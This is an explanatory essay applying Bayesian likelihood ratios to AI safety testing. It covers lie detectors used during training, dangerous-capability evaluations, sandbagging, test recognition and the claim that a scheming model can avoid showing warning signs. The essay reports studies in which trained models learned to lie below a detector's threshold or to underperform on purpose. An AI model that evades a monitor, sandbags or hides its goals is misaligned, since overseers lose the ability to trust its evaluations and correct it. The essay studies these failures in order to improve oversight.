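The last result is impossible, so either at least one input is wrong or chance has pushed the flag rate below its expected value. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often gives negative values and treats the error rates as known when researchers have only estimated them.

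Errors in sensitivity affect the base-rate estimate much less than errors in the false-positive rate. If the sensitivity were 70% instead of 95%, the estimate would rise only from 0.21% to 0.29%. But a false-positive rate of 1% based on ten false alarms in 1,000 honest cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, so the base rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7%.

Medical surveys have the same problem. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

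In an early coronavirus survey in Santa Clara County, California, 1.5% of people tested positive. The Stanford team estimated an infection rate of 0.7% to 1.8%. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened this range to 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's error rates to differ between laboratories. Another reanalysis, cited in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, gave a range of 0% to 2.1%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) warn in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* that estimates for any rare disease can depend heavily on uncertainty about the test's error rates.

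If an operator has the resources, a better option is to review a random sample of flagged cases, which measures precision directly. The base rate is then the flag rate times precision, divided by sensitivity. If reviewers confirmed 17% of the flagged conversations in the example, the estimate would be 0.012 × 0.17 / 0.95, or about 0.21%, without knowing the false-positive rate. This method still requires reviewers who can recognise a true case and a sensitivity figure that holds for the cases the detector missed.

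### Training with the detector

A detector's sensitivity can also change when the model it monitors learns from its outputs. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has studied this with lie detectors that help to grade a model's answers during training. In Cundy and Gleave's simulated set-up, flagged answers go to a careful, expensive grader who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheaper grader who can be fooled by a good lie. The model receives a higher reward for an undetected lie than for the truth, and a penalty for a detected lie. Such training could teach the model to be honest or to evade the detector.

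In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models that learned by trying out their own answers became mostly honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, but mostly deceptive when it caught fewer than about 70%. In one case, the detector caught 57% of the lies in the original dataset. After training, 93% of the model's answers were lies, and almost all of them scored below the detector's threshold, so the 57% sensitivity no longer applied to that model. Many of its lies still scored higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

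Models were also more honest when they learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of their own attempts, or when training kept them close to an honest starting model.

Cundy and Gleave saw no clear effect of model size in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In a later FAR.AI study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues extended the tests to models of up to 405 billion parameters. When the detector was set to catch 99% of lies during grading, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained model's answers for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. The drop is encouraging, although 14% is still high. The trend was weaker with less sensitive detectors, and the researchers did few runs at the largest size.

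The false-positive rate was less stable when the detector's training data changed. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the model flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers from Llama and 43% to 67% from Qwen. They advise developers to invest in representative training data for the detector before scaling up.

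### What a report on a detector should state

Abbasi and colleagues make seven recommendations for evaluating detectors of hijacked agents, and most of them apply to other detectors too. They recommend that researchers report precision at stated base rates, using a threshold set without looking at the test data. Researchers should report the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless case and the sensitivity for each kind of attack. If they test a detector on a second benchmark, they should also train the same type of detector on that benchmark to see whether it can succeed there.

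The recommendations also include testing features that an attacker controls. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the combined detector's sensitivity from 77% to 3%, but the researchers did not check whether the longer attacks still worked on an agent.

A report should also explain who or what assigned the labels and how many labels changed on review. It should give a confidence interval for each error rate and the number of cases used to calculate it, especially if there were no false alarms. If the model's developers used the detector in training, they should measure sensitivity again on the trained model and check the results with a second detector that they kept out of training.

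## What a negative test or an absence of warning signs shows

A test that flags nothing is also evidence, and how much it shows depends mainly on the test's sensitivity. The likelihood ratio of a negative result compares how often positive and negative cases go unflagged:

**negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity**

For the clear Diseasitis strip, the ratio was 1:7. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more a negative result lowers the odds.

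Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The developer's test misses 40% of models with the capability and clears 90% of those without it. Of 100 such models, 30 would have the capability, and the test would clear 12 of them along with 63 of the other 70. So 12 of the 75 cleared models, or 16%, would have the capability. In odds form, prior odds of 3:7 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9 give posterior odds of 4:21.

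Better specificity would hardly help. Even if the test cleared every incapable model, 12 of the 82 cleared models, about 15%, would still have the dangerous capability. The negative likelihood ratio can never be lower than the share of capable models the test misses, so a test needs high sensitivity to rule out a danger.

| Sensitivity (specificity 90%) | Negative likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after a negative result |
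|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.44 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 4.5% |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.5% |

This test would need a sensitivity of about 98% to bring the probability below 1%. A test may have few enough false positives for its alarms to be believable and still have a much lower sensitivity.

### Why dangerous-capability evaluations miss things

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes dangerous-capability evaluations, which give a model proxy tasks to measure how close it is to a capability that could enable severe harm. A positive case is a model that has the capability. Developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they often set the alarm threshold below the dangerous level as a safety buffer. This raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms.

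Nobody knows how sensitive these evaluations are, because measuring sensitivity would take a collection of models already known to be dangerous, so the 60% above is invented. There is better evidence about why an evaluation might miss a capable model.

One reason is weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluator fails to get the model's best performance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models use far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. Raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by an average of 12 percentage points. In half of those runs the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and without that feedback the gain was 8 points. Scores also rose by about 12 points on a mathematics benchmark, though it had only 12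 problems, and barely changed on a medical benchmark.

On 71 hacking exercises, the tests most directly relevant to danger, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. Newer models tended to make better use of large budgets, so an evaluation with a fixed budget may become less sensitive as models improve. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

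An evaluation can also leave out the tasks that matter. If none of its tasks test for the dangerous capability, capable and incapable models pass equally often, so the negative likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the prior unchanged.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a gap of this kind. During limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Some of it consisted of steps that looked acceptable one at a time. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed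 to be low-severity. But a replay only measures sensitivity to failures that somebody has already found. (These evaluations concerned what the model tends to do, not what it is able to do, but the arithmetic is the same.)

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from harmless ones. They classified one of five correctly at first, and two of five with more tools. That shows sandbagging would be hard to detect, but it doesn't show that it is happening. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can sandbag when told to, but there was not yet evidence of them attempting it spontaneously.

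*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites further evidence that models recognise tests. Measurements of models' internal activity found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which open-weight models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested, and two in which such reasoning made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized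 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effect varies between models in both direction and size.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That decision seems right. If a misaligned model would also have behaved well once it recognised the test, good behaviour was little evidence of alignment (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and many readers would have taken a pass as much stronger evidence.

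Monitoring a model in use can catch some of what testing misses, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Acting on an inconclusive test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which adds stronger safeguards against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had made that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it could not rule out the risk with Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI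 Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

This policy treats an inconclusive test as a positive one, which makes sense when the precaution does little harm compared with a miss. In the example above, the odds of danger after a negative result were 4:21, so by the rule for acting on an alarm, safeguards are worth applying if their benefit when the model is dangerous is more than about five times the harm they do when it isn't. The drawbacks of the ASL-3 safeguards are modest and mostly reversible, since Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate questions and said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

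The company's later biology decisions went the other way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1. In November, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2.

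The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed. He quoted mixed results. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that a modest improvement had carried the model over the threshold, but doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. He expected that someone would eventually find a way around these models' weaknesses. If that happened after release, the evaluation would have missed the capability because its elicitation was too weak, however carefully Anthropic had run it.

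He also asked, reasonably, what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If nobody has said which results would count as a flag, the evaluation has no defined sensitivity, and outsiders can't work out how much a negative result should reassure them.

### A trial that found no significant effect

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

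How reassuring a negative result is depends on the trial's statistical power, the probability of finding a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Power is the trial's sensitivity, and it varies with the size of the effect. The researchers had planned for about 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but far fewer people did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the power was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and about 73% if it tripled them.

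If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have missed the effect 64% of the time. If such a trial also finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none, the negative likelihood ratio for a doubling is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who initially thought "no effect" and "doubled odds" equally likely should still give the doubling a 40% chance after the negative result. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.28, and starting from equal odds would leave a 22% chance.

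The confidence interval is more informative than the label "not significant". The trial's best estimate is that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include a doubling, but a tripling is above their upper limit.

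Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Participants may also have got less help from the models than they could have, since they had only four hours of training with AI and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

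The trial is also some evidence that ordinary capability evaluations produce false positives. The same models had scored very well on written biology benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues conclude that such scores may overstate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory. But the models date from mid-2025, so the result can't rule much out for newer models.

### Signs that never appeared

Outside formal tests, people often reason from the fact that nothing bad has happened yet. The Arbital guide takes an example from Robyn Dawes's book *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*. At a congressional hearing in February 1942 on whether Japanese Americans on the West Coast were a threat, a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general (the guide calls him governor, but he became governor the next year), replied that the lack of sabotage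 was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that the saboteurs were waiting.

Yudkowsky explains this with a likelihood ratio. Sabotage is more likely if a conspiracy exists than if none does, so an absence of sabotage is less likely if one exists. The likelihood ratio for an absence of sabotage is therefore below 1, and a period without sabotage can only lower the probability of a conspiracy, whatever the exact numbers are.

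There is some truth in Warren's remark. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no conspiracy, a 10% chance of one that commits sabotage whenever it can, and a 10% chance of one that waits for an invasion. If the impatient group had only a 20% chance of staying quiet this long, a quiet period lowers the probability of an impatient group to about 2% and slightly raises that of a patient one, to about 11%. The total probability of a conspiracy still falls, from 20% to 13%.

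The absence of warning signs may only slightly lower the probability that a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues hidden goals and conceals this from the people overseeing it. Suppose a scheming model shows no warning sign 80% of the time and a harmless model shows none 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a warning sign is then 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, which lowers a 10% prior only to about 8%. A warning sign would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the same prior to 69%.

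If ten checks each had this ratio and erred independently, ten clean results would lower the 10% to about 1.3%. But if the same 80% of scheming models pass every check, ten clean results would lower it no more than one does.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the guilty are more likely than the innocent to show the sign. That was safe to assume about sabotage, but it is less safe when a scheming model is careful never to look suspicious and harmless models sometimes look suspicious by accident. If scheming models stayed clean 99.9% of the time and harmless ones 99%, a clean record would be very slight evidence of scheming and would raise the 10% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That increase would be too small a reason to consider clean models dangerous, so the practical conclusion would be that the check is useless.

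### When there is no population to count

The school nurse could find out how common Diseasitis was by counting sick students. Nobody can count the worlds in which an AI system caused a catastrophe, so the prior for such an event is a judgement. Reasonable people's judgements differ widely, and a single figure hides this. It's better to carry a range through the calculation, here using the figures for the scheming model:

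| Prior | After a clean record | After a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 10% | 8% | 69% |
| 30% | 26% | 90% |

People who disagreed before seeing a clean record will disagree about as much afterwards. They may still agree on the likelihood ratio, and an evaluator who reports it separately lets each reader apply their own prior. The ratio in this example is a guess, so it should have a range too.

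A developer's track record can help set the prior probability that a new model is harmful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. Suppose a developer had released 50 models and knew that all of them were harmless. By the 3/*n* rule, that record would rule out only rates of harmful models above about 6%. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, would give the next model a 1 in 52 chance of being harmful, or about 2%. Both figures assume that the next model resembles the earlier ones. The *Risk Report* lists as one limitation of its argument that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

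### The fire-alarm debate

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that people should not expect a clear signal before AI reaches broadly human-level ability. The essay draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

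Yudkowsky argues that smoke is already evidence of fire, and that a fire alarm lets people react to it without looking foolish. He expected no equivalent alarm for advanced AI, because he thought experts would keep disagreeing until very late. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge when it will come. Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he and his brother flew in 1903.

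Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 with *Beyond fire alarms*. Grace thought the fire alarm was a poor model of how people act on a danger. Groups often respond to ambiguous evidence as it builds up, even without a decisive signal, and fear of embarrassment is only one of the things that can hold them back.

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree mainly about how groups behave. Yudkowsky's point about what the absence of an alarm shows is hard to dispute. If an agreed alarm would come before only one in ten such breakthroughs, its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 and lowers a 10% prior probability of a breakthrough to about 9%. Grace's reply doesn't make that absence more reassuring, but it suggests that people can act on weaker signs.

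Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 supports Grace somewhat, since the company took precautions without a decisive test result. OpenAI's pause is weaker support because it came after the failures occurred. Both were also decisions by a single company about its own model, while Yudkowsky was worried about whole fields and societies, in which everyone can wait for somebody else to react first.

How early to act depends on the benefits and harms of acting as well as the evidence. After a clean record, the priors in the table leave odds of scheming between about 1:120 and 1:3. If a precaution would do 200 times as much good if the model is scheming as it would do harm if the model isn't, it is worth taking at any of those odds. If it would do only five times as much good as harm, it is worth taking only near the top of the range. Extra monitoring might be a precaution of the first kind, and abandoning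 a useful model could easily be one of the second.

Misses get most of the attention because a catastrophe may be impossible to undo, but false alarms can also do lasting harm. Repeated false alarms make people trust the next warning less, and some responses to them hurt people directly. The United States interned Japanese Americans based on fears like Warren's. He later wrote, in a passage quoted by the literary quarterly VQR, that it had been wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty".
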